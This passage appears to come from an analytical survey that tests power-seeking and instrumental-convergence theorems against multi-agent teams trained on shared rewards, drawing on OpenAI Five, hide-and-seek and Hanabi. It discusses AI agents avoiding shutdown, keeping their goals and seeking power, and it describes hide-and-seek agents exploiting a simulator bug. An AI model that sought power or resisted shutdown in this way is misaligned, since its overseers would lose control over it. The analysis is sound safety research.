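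Turner and Tadepalli's framework is more suitable because it works with *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to final outcomes. One can list every lottery that some joint policy produces and check whether the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. However, each swap of outcomes must also leave the complete list of available lotteries unchanged. The swaps in the hub example meet this condition because the team can reach each of A, B, C and D with certainty.

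Separate information can break this symmetry. Suppose a lock guards the hub and opens only if the agents win the CHSH game, which they can do with probability at most 3/4 unless they communicate. If the lock stays shut, they get D. The team can achieve a lottery with a 3/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of D. Swapping A and D would turn this into a 3/4 chance of B and a 1/4 chance of A, which the team can't achieve because its chance of D is always at least 1/4. The theorem's condition therefore fails. But trying to open the lock is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions, because it is the better choice whenever A, B or C is better than D. The theorem's condition is sufficient for power-seeking but not necessary, so a team that does not meet it may still seek power.

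It also matters when the rewards become known. If the target stays the same throughout training, the training process can build it into both rules, and the agents never have to discuss it. The team's average score over many possible targets is then

E[max V(π)],

where the process picks the best joint policy π separately for each reward function. If the target changes in every episode and no agent sees it, the same joint policy has to serve for all of them, and the best average score falls to

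max E[V(π)].

The difference is large even in the hub example. The following figures assume that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Who knows the rewards | Best average score | How often the team should use the hub |
|---|---|---|
| The training process, which sets both rules for a fixed target | 4/5 | 3/4 of reward functions |
| Both agents, in each episode | 4/5 | 3/4 of episodes |
| Only the second agent, which picks the outcome | 4/5 | 3/4 of episodes |
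| Only the first agent, which cannot send messages | 2/3 | 1/2 of episodes |
| Neither agent | 1/2 | No preference |

In the fourth case, the second agent has to pick the same outcome every time, for example B. The first agent can then choose only between B and D by pressing or waiting, so the hub loses its advantage. A message naming the best outcome would restore the score to 4/5. Letting the first agent press late would also do so, because it could use the length of its wait to signal which outcome its partner should pick, much as Witsenhausen's first agent sends information through its action.

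The theorems therefore fit teams trained on one fixed metric better than teams that receive a new goal with every task. The second kind can still meet the conditions if a user's instructions reach every member that needs them, for example through a shared task brief. Communication may be a convergent goal for such teams. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney proves that when one set of lotteries strictly contains another, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. Adding a free message channel never removes a lottery from a team's set, and it often adds some.

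### Discounting, short episodes and imperfect training

The hub's advantage also depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the team stays in its final outcome and collects that outcome's reward at every later step. Going through the hub delays the first reward by one step, so the hub is better only if γ times the best of A, B and C exceeds D. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true for a fraction 3γ/4 of reward functions, so D is optimal for most of them when γ is below 2/3. If the route through the hub takes four steps longer than the route to D, the hub is optimal for only 49% of reward functions even when γ = 0.9.

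Short episodes have the same effect. If an episode ends T steps after the agents choose whether to press, the hub is optimal for a fraction 3(T − 1)/(4T) of reward functions. That is 3/8 for two steps, half for three, and about two thirds for ten. Both results assume that the hub itself gives no reward. If its reward came from the same distribution as the others, the discounted fraction would be 1/2 + γ/4, which is never below half. But acquiring computers or money usually brings a team no reward until it uses them, so a hub without a reward seems the more realistic model.

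These numbers do not contradict Turner and colleagues' results. Their result for every discount rate doesn't cover the hub, because no route through it is a relabelled copy of the direct route to D. Their average-reward theorem does cover the hub, but it doesn't account for delays. They left to future work the connection between their average-reward results about optimal actions and discount rates slightly below 1.

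If training gets the team to within 0.1 of the best score, the team has to go to the hub only when some outcome there beats D by more than 0.1. This is true for about 65% of reward functions, or about 50% if the allowed shortfall is 0.25. The conclusion therefore weakens gradually as the allowed shortfall grows. A near-optimal team may also go to the hub when it doesn't have to.

A training process that gets stuck is a bigger problem. If both agents start by waiting, they stay stuck, like the pair that kept listening for the tiger, because pressing alone still leads to D. A process that changes one member at a time, and only when the score improves, will leave the team at D for every reward function. This process is not retargetable to the hub, just as DQN is not retargetable beyond the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The joint optimum would use the hub 3/4 of the time, but the trained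 team never would. Whether step 3 applies to a real team therefore depends on how well its training explores *joint* changes in behaviour. The team's score on other tasks may not show this.

### What a count of permutations can predict

The philosophical objections concern the step from "most reward functions" to a prediction about an actual system. Thorstad calls permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent maximizes the values it has, not rearrangements of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and this isn't a matter of luck, even though many permutations of those values favour robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would increase the number of permutations that favour crime, but it would hardly make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

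The same objection applies to the hub. If the developers give D the highest reward, an optimal team gets D, and the 18 arrangements that favour the hub have no influence on it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about how people choose rewards, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but replied that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems do not establish that such a reward is hard to find, though it may well be.

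For a team trained on one known metric, it makes more sense to examine what that metric favours than to count what permutations of the reward would favour. A team that earns more by serving more customers probably benefits from extra computing power, but a team that loses points for every computer it uses may not. The permutation count is more useful when nobody knows what goal a future system will have.

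The count also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, going there is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, if we replaced D with four harmless outcomes that have independent rewards, the hub would be optimal for only 3/7 of reward functions.

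Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would not, because its states are too similar to be worth choosing between, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour and cannot support the argument about shutdown either. A defender could insist that outcomes count separately only if plausible rewards distinguish them. This seems reasonable, but it replaces the theorem's symmetry with a judgment about which rewards are plausible.

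Thorstad also objects that the theorems support a different premise from the one the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent that avoids shutdown would be hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but avoiding shutdown does not show that it would try. Thorstad reports a similarly limited conclusion from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if one assumes little about the designers, the only convergent aims are keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The hub example fits within these limits because it shows only a team keeping its options open.

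Tarsney's observation that power often cannot rank an agent's options rests on a proof that no measure of power can order every pair of situations and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. The problem arises with lotteries, which teams with separate information often face. For example, with four possible outcomes, an agent in one situation can rule out any single outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another situation, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

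An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, for a score of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, for a score of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither situation gives both agents more power than the other does. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer to have such power if it were easy to get. A narrow team with a limited set of tools is far from having it, so the thesis predicts less about that team.

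### Goals that survive training

All the results so far treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), Turner was confident about their implications, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner later became more cautious. According to a note now at the top of a related article by Jacob Stavrianos on Turner's website, it is a misconception that rewards specify goals. In many cases, the note says, a reward changes the network without specifying its goal, acting more like a learning rate for each piece of data.

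This threatens the link between the theorems and any trained system, whether it has one member or many. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to repair that link by considering the goals an agent might learn. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". The two goals require different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

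Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in states that the agent never visited during training did not affect its behaviour during training, so permuting them produces another compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, one can swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The new goal favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough, because it can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward many times. With n such states to swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

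Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the proof relies on. The agent learns a goal, and every compatible goal is equally likely. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent discounts the future only slightly. From the new state, the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Thorstad's objection to permutations applies to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, because training may favour simple or familiar goals over strange ones.

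A team adds another difficulty, because its members would have to learn the *same* goal. Suppose two robots are trained to carry a crate together to a coin at the end of a corridor. One might learn to go to the coin while the other learns to go to the end of the corridor. They would cooperate in training but pull the crate in different directions once someone moved the coin. Members that share one set of weights, as Avalon-M1's do, may be more likely to learn matching goals, though their roles and contexts could still lead them to pursue different ones. The button-pressing agents need not have learned any goal. The rule "press, then pick B" is enough to produce the second agent's behavior, and it doesn't specify what the agent would do if asked to shut down.

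### Power between agents with different goals

Other work extends POWER to several agents to study a different question, conflict among them. In Stavrianos's version, developed with Turner as mentor, each player has a randomly assigned goal and chooses an action without knowing the other players' goals for certain. A player's power is the highest reward it can expect given the other players' strategies, averaged over its own possible goals. In a chess game between beginners, both players can have the power to win, because either could exploit the other's mistakes.

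Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total reward. The two are equal exactly when every player responds optimally to the others. As players get better, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, and power becomes scarce. This may describe competing companies or rival AI systems, but it doesn't describe a team with one shared reward, because no member gains from another's loss.

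Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much power as if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted. The hub example shows that this is not true of every equilibrium. If both agents always wait, neither can do better by changing its own actions alone, and each has a power of only 1/2. Each would have a power of 4/5 if it could also choose its partner's actions. Agents with a shared reward have no conflicting goals, but they can still lack power because they fail to coordinate.

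Conflict returns when the team meets people or systems outside it. The team's POWER measures what the team could achieve, without subtracting what others lose. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and will not defer, one person's power to get an outcome depends on others lacking the power to prevent it. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

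## What agents learn from a shared reward

Step 2 of the argument assumes that training brings a team close to its best joint policy. Most training methods change the agents' policies in small steps toward higher expected team reward. How well this works depends on what each agent can learn about its own actions from the shared score.

### One gradient for the whole team

Let R be the total reward that the team earns in one episode, and let θᵢ be the adjustable numbers in agent i's policy, usually the weights of a neural network. The team's expected reward is

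J = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over every possible episode τ, and P(τ) is its probability. The *policy gradient* is the derivative of J with respect to the weights, or the direction of change that raises J fastest. Changing the weights changes how likely each episode is, but not what it scores. Because the derivative of P is P times the derivative of log P,

∇J = E[R × ∇ log P(τ)].

The probability of an episode is a long product. It contains the probability that each agent gave to each action it took, along with probabilities that belong to the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on anyone's weights, and if each agent has its own weights, the other agents' terms don't depend on θᵢ. For agent i, that leaves

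∇ᵢJ = E[R × Σₜ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)],

where aᵢₜ is the agent's action at step t and hᵢₜ is its own history. The gradient for the whole team is a list of these terms, one per agent, and the same R multiplies each of them. In practice, each agent makes the actions it took more likely after an episode with a high score than after one with a low score. If the agents share one set of weights, as in Avalon-M1, their terms are added together.

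Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that separate learners that follow this rule make exactly the same changes as a central program that adjusts the whole team, as long as they learn at the same time from the same episodes and reward. This is good evidence for step 1. The training process can be a single optimizer of the joint policy even if every agent runs its own learning program and none knows what the others did.

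But the rule does not require any agent to represent the team's score. R is a multiplier in the update, and the agent need not observe it. Peshkin and colleagues trained two simulated soccer players that had no memory and could see only the neighbouring squares and who had the ball. The players learned to cooperate, in that the team did worse against two of three opponents when it was not allowed to pass. Neither player could tell where it was relative to the goal, so Peshkin and colleagues suspected that each passed whenever it met an opponent. Against larger teams, the players learned to rush to their own goal and stay there. Both habits helped the team's score, but a player could follow them without representing that score.

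### Why a shared score is noisy

Suppose each of N agents packs one box per episode and gets it right half the time, independently of the others. The team earns one point per correct box, and every agent learns from the team's total score. Each box adds 1/4 to the score's variance, for a total of N/4, so an agent's own work explains only 1/N of the variation in the score.

With ten agents, an agent that packs its box correctly raises the expected score by one point, but the other nine boxes make the score vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a hundred agents, that standard deviation is about 5. An agent will often pack its box correctly in an episode with a low score, and the update makes those actions less likely. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

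Sharing weights can offset this when the agents do similar jobs, because each episode then gives the same network N examples of the same choice. That may be one reason Avalon-M1's simple recipe works. Sharing weights helps less when the jobs differ.

### Working out who contributed

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent or action contributed to the team's score. A direct approach is the *difference reward*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed. It compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ instead:

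Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with cᵢ in place of aᵢ).

In the packing example, if the default is to leave the box unpacked, the other agents' boxes cancel out and the noise disappears. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward. The drawback is that someone has to choose a sensible default and simulate the alternative for every agent.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided the extra simulations with a method called COMA. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected future reward Q for any joint action. The critic then compares the action that agent i took with the average over all the actions the agent might have taken, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

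Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, a with a′ in place of aᵢ).

An agent that packs its box correctly half the time would get +1/2 for a correct box and −1/2 for a mistake, whatever the other agents did. Foerster and colleagues proved that subtracting this average leaves the expected gradient unchanged. COMA therefore still trains the agents to maximize the same team reward, but with less noisy updates.

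"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In battles with three marines on each side, COMA's teams won 87% of the time on average. Teams with a similar critic but without the counterfactual comparison won 83%, and teams whose agents learned independently won 47% or 56%, depending on the version. In a harder battle with two kinds of unit, COMA's teams won 47% on average, while a simple hand-written strategy won 63%.

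Another approach, *value factorization*, splits the team's expected reward into one part per agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximated it by a sum,

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N),

and trained the parts on the team reward alone. Once training is over, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, and together these choices maximize the sum. In one of their games, two agents fetched objects and carried them to a drop-off point. An agent's part of the value rose shortly before its own deliveries, even though the game never revealed which agent had earned a reward.

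The best-known successor, QMIX, allows more complicated combinations than a sum, as long as raising one agent's part never lowers the total. The QMIX paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that an individual part in the simple sum does not by itself estimate any expected return. An agent can therefore act on a number that is useful to the team without estimating how well the team will do.

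COMA and value factorization are both forms of *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, the learning program can use information from every agent, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved that training with a better-informed critic does not necessarily make agents cooperate better. It compared a critic that uses every agent's history with one that uses only the history of the agent being trained. If both have learned the correct values, they give that agent the same average update, and the updates from the critic that uses every history are at least as noisy.

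In their example, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3 points, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the agent that chooses the drink picks at random, a critic that receives both choices assigns cereal a value of 3 or 0, depending on the drink. A critic that receives only the food choice always assigns cereal 1.5. The average is the same, but the first critic adds the randomness of the partner's choice to the food agent's training signal.

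The theorem does not contradict the StarCraft results, because it does not account for the critic's training time, which can be shorter when the critic has more information. COMA's comparison also removes some of the noise. But Lyu and colleagues found no large differences between the types of critic on most of the standard tests they tried.

Developers can also skip credit assignment, because a noisy team reward can be enough to improve a team. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which OpenAI used for its game-playing team OpenAI Five, is a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which PPO agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. Their own results with Avalon-M1 show that a shared score can train language models too. Other developers do estimate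 individual credit for language models. For example, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes one agent and checks how the result changes, with mixed gains.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) presents a small game in which learning usually fails to reach the best result. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

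| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint policy is obvious from the table: both agents should play A and earn 11. But agents that start out choosing at random have to judge each action by its average result against a random partner. For the row agent, the averages are

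- A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 ≈ −5.7
- C: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 ≈ 1.7

C also looks best to the column agent, with an average of about 3.7, so both agents drift towards C, where they earn 5. If they keep experimenting, the row agent finds that B earns 6 against a partner who plays C. Once the row agent switches to B, the column agent finds that B earns 7. Both agents then stay at B, because an agent that switches to A on its own gets −30 and one that switches to C on its own gets at most 6. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their simulations.

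The row agent may do better by avoiding A even if its partner often plays A. If the column agent plays A with probability p and B otherwise, A earns the row agent 41p − 30 on average, while C earns 0. The row agent should therefore choose A only if p is above 30/41, or about 73%.

Knowing more about the rewards doesn't necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that learned the value of every pair of actions, and these performed about as well as agents that tracked only their own. They could work out that A with A was best, but they still based their choices on what they expected their partner to do. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, agents with either type of critic settled on C with C, for a reward of 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always reached 11.

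A single controller can make the pair "A and A" more likely without making "A and B" more likely. Separate agents can't, because an agent that plays A more often does so whatever its partner chooses. Peshkin and colleagues' equivalence therefore means that separate learners follow the same gradient as a central program that adjusts their separate policies, but not the same gradient as a single agent that controls every action. Peshkin and colleagues also proved that gradient methods can get stuck at any joint policy where a change by any one agent alone would make the team worse off, such as both agents playing B.

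Value factorization also has a problem with this game. The row agent should prefer A to B if its partner plays A, and B to A if its partner plays B. Neither a sum nor QMIX's more general combination can represent the table correctly, because in both, the ranking of an agent's actions can't reverse when its partner's action changes.

Some methods do reach 11. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) makes agents less likely to abandon an action over bad results that their partner may have caused. In a repeated version of the game, it earned 275 points per episode, while PPO with a centralized critic earned 175, which is consistent with 11 and 7 points a round over 25 rounds. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that the method MAT also finds the best policy, because its second agent sees what the first one chose. Researchers still test new methods on the game, for example in *QSIM* (2026).

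The climbing game is a counterexample to any general claim that training on one team reward finds the joint optimum, even with two agents, nine outcomes and no hidden information. Agents stuck at B with B are in the same position as the button-pressing pair that never reached the hub. The game is an extreme case, though, since few real tasks penalize a failed attempt at cooperation so heavily, and agents that begin with a strong tendency to play A would do well.

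### Lazy agents

A team can also learn to leave all the work to one agent. Sunehag and colleagues found such "lazy agents" when they trained a two-agent team as a single agent, with one network that received both agents' observations and output both actions. Once one agent becomes useful, the other's experiments tend to get in its way and lower the team's score, so training discourages the second agent from trying anything. In their illustration, a soccer team learns from the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

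In tests on three kinds of task in small mazes, value factorization did much better than either the single network or independent learners, but it didn't always prevent laziness. When two agents had to fetch objects through one narrow corridor, the laziness persisted in agents with separate weights, while agents that shared weights and received a label for their role learned the task perfectly.

The single network's failure suggests that a single optimizer isn't necessarily an effective one. The network had all the information and complete control, like the planner who solves a team's problem in theory, yet it learned less well than several partly separate policies. One difficulty is the number of choices, since two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions. The single controller didn't have this difficulty in the climbing game, which has only nine joint actions.

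Shared rewards can also teach an agent to accept a loss for the team. In another of the maze tasks, lemons blocked the way to the apples. Each apple the first agent ate added 10 points, and each lemon it ate took away 10. For the second agent, both amounts were only 1 point. The best plan was for the second agent to eat the lemons in the path and leave the apples to the first. Like Witsenhausen's first agent, the second agent would look wasteful if judged alone.

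### Changing partners

An agent that scores well with its teammates may have learned to pursue the team's objective, or it may have learned habits that happen to fit those teammates. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by training several teams separately and then mixing their members. *Self-play* is the score of agents that trained together, and *cross-play* is the score of agents from different training runs that play together without practising first. Coordinating with unfamiliar partners in this way is called *zero-shot coordination*.

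*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Another pair may settle on a different lever, so agents from different pairs usually fail to match. If strangers each pick one of the nine at random, they match only about 11% of the time. They do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which they can do without prior agreement because it is the only one that stands out.

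Other-Play finds such solutions by changing the training objective. In each episode, it randomly relabels the game's interchangeable parts, differently for each agent, so a rule like "always pull lever four" stops working. In the lever game, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents they hadn't trained with.

The main test for this research has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give one another hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that agents that train together can invent private codes. For example, a hint of "blue" may tell the partner to play its leftmost card, whatever the colour. These codes raise the score but are useless with anyone who doesn't know them.

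Other-Play removes only some of these codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports the following averages for its agents in three-player Hanabi:

| Partners of the Other-Play agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copies of the same agent | 23.98 |
| Agents from other training runs | 17.36 |
| A bot trained to imitate human players | 12.18 |

The rules and team reward are the same in every row, so the loss of almost half the points comes entirely from the change of partner. Off-Belief Learning, a method designed to stop agents from relying on such codes, had a much smaller gap between self-play and cross-play and did better with the imitation bot.

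These results show that a high team score is weak evidence that each member has learned the team's objective in a form it could use elsewhere. But a low score with strangers does not prove that an agent has failed to learn it. In the lever game, even a player who understood the reward perfectly could not reliably earn 1 point with a stranger. Similarly, a British driver who drives on the left in France has the same aim as the other drivers but follows the wrong convention. A more informative test would check whether an agent changes its behaviour after the first failure. The lever and Hanabi tests mostly use fixed policies, so they can't distinguish an agent that lacks the objective from one that lacks information about its partner.

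Researchers have also used partner-swapping in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a cramped kitchen. There too, agents trained only with one another tend to develop strategies that work poorly with people. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied a harder version where the partner is sometimes out of sight. Their agents estimate where the partner is and how it tends to behave from what has happened so far. When paired with partners it had not trained with, this method had the best average score of those compared in Overcooked and two other environments. Explicitly modeling partners apparently helps agents in a way that the other training methods did not reliably provide.

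Other recent work changes the experience agents get in training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that training with many different partners to prevent narrow habits often fails to produce agents that cope well with new ones. The paper's method instead blocks off parts of the environment during training, which exposes agents to a wider range of imperfect partners. The paper reports better coordination with both unfamiliar agents and humans. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) encourages agents to attend to the same prominent objects, much as people do when they work together. Agents that haven't trained together can use these objects to coordinate without agreeing on a code beforehand, and this improved on methods that only discourage arbitrary conventions.

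There is also some evidence that the gains are not specific to one research group's software. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the learning program for the cooperative card game Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that played well with their own partners. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, about the same as the 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The study covers only one game and one method. It also cites a 2025 finding by Johannes Forkel and colleagues that ordinary training settings, such as how strongly training rewards randomness in an agent's choices, can noticeably change how well separately trained agents cooperate. So two teams trained on the same reward can differ in how much their members depend on one another's habits.

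## Teams trained to play games

Three projects from 2018 and 2019 showed that shared rewards can produce skilled teams with enough training. OpenAI Five gradually blended each agent's own reward with the team's, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents shared one reward from the start, and DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents each learned their own reward.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. During a match of about 45 minutes, heroes collect gold and experience that make them stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one neural network, to play a version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The copies learned by playing against themselves and earlier versions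 for ten months, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day). In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting a game as a win if the humans abandoned it.

Each copy had its own memory and chose its own hero's actions. OpenAI (2018) explained in an early account that the copies had no channel for messages. They hardly needed one, because Dota 2 shows each player whatever any teammate can see. The team's members therefore had nearly the same information, so their problem was close to a single agent's POMDP.

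The reward was less unified. Each hero i earned a score ρᵢ for events such as gaining gold, dying or winning. Training then used a blend of that score and the team's average, ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

OpenAI called the weight τ "team spirit". At τ = 0, each hero learns only from its own score, and at τ = 1, all five receive the same reward.

The blend changes who receives the reward but not the team's total. Suppose a hero can give up 1 point so that a teammate gains g points. This raises the hero's own reward only if

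g > 1 + 5(1 − τ)/τ.

When τ = 0.3, the teammate has to gain more than 12.7 points. The threshold falls to 2.25 points when τ = 0.8 and to 1 point when τ = 1. A planner that maximized the team's total would make the trade whenever the teammate gained more than 1 point, whatever the value of τ. Raising team spirit therefore brings each hero's incentives closer to the planner's.

In OpenAI's 2018 account, team spirit rose from 0 to 1 during training, while the 2019 paper gives 0.3 to 1 for the full run. The low starting value was a form of credit assignment, giving each hero a clearer signal about its own actions while it learned to fight. In small experiments on early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1 would be best later on.

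A second training run, Rerun, used about a fifth of the computation and raised team spirit only to 0.8, yet the team it produced won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. So the strongest version never trained on a fully shared reward. The team that beat the world champions was also far from optimal, so superhuman play is not enough to establish step 2.

Training also sometimes got stuck. The heroes began moving along one lane as a group of five, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes and penalizing them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this had helped little. An engineer also found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero let it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believed that training had missed this improvement because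 it barely changed the detailed reward used as the training metric, which was not quite the same as winning.

The heroes made sacrifices for one another. OpenAI observed in 2018 that the team repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. It also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually put last. A professional commentator compared the team to "five selfless players". By the end of training, the team concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams often do. Team spirit gives heroes a reason to play this way, because a hero that leaves gold to a teammate shares in what the teammate achieves with it. But the team-spirit experiments compared playing strength, not how often heroes made sacrifices, so this explanation is inferred from the incentives.

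Some evidence suggests that the heroes' networks carried information about the team's next move. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's memory, whether that hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building. In one game against the champions, the predictions for two heroes rose when they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when opponents chased them away. Predictions for heroes who were busy elsewhere on the map differed from those for the attackers. This goes beyond the soccer players of Peshkin and colleagues, which probably just passed whenever they met an opponent. Still, a network can contain a prediction about an attack without having the attack as a goal.

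The heroes could also play, to some extent, with unfamiliar partners. At the 2019 finals, OpenAI reported that the heroes had a "rudimentary ability" to play alongside humans, even though they had trained only to beat other bots.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each episode, nobody earned a reward and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

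Each team's progress created a new problem for the other, which led to six strategies in turn:

| Episodes so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
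| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", exploits a quirk of the simulator. An agent can move itself even when it is not standing on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it takes the box along.

The hiders also divided the work. They often fetched separate boxes for a shelter, and in a simpler version of the game, one hider passed a box to another that was bringing in the ramp. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. If each of three hiders worked as fast as a lone hider, they would lock three times as many boxes, but each game had only three to nine boxes, so the figures may understate how well they cooperated. The agents shared one set of weights and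 received no reward for taking particular roles, so their different positions and observations were apparently enough to give them different jobs.

The agents trained with a centralized critic that could see the whole area. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what each agent could see, the agents never got beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation. Because the agents did not use the critic after training, training was more centralized than the team it produced.

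### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Players can also "tag" an opponent, which sends that opponent back to their own base. A match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions per agent, and the agents learned nothing from a single reward for the result at the end.

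The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate capture the flag. Each agent had its own table w that assigned a reward to each kind of event:

rₜ = w(ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the event at step t. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to maximize the discounted sum of these internal rewards.

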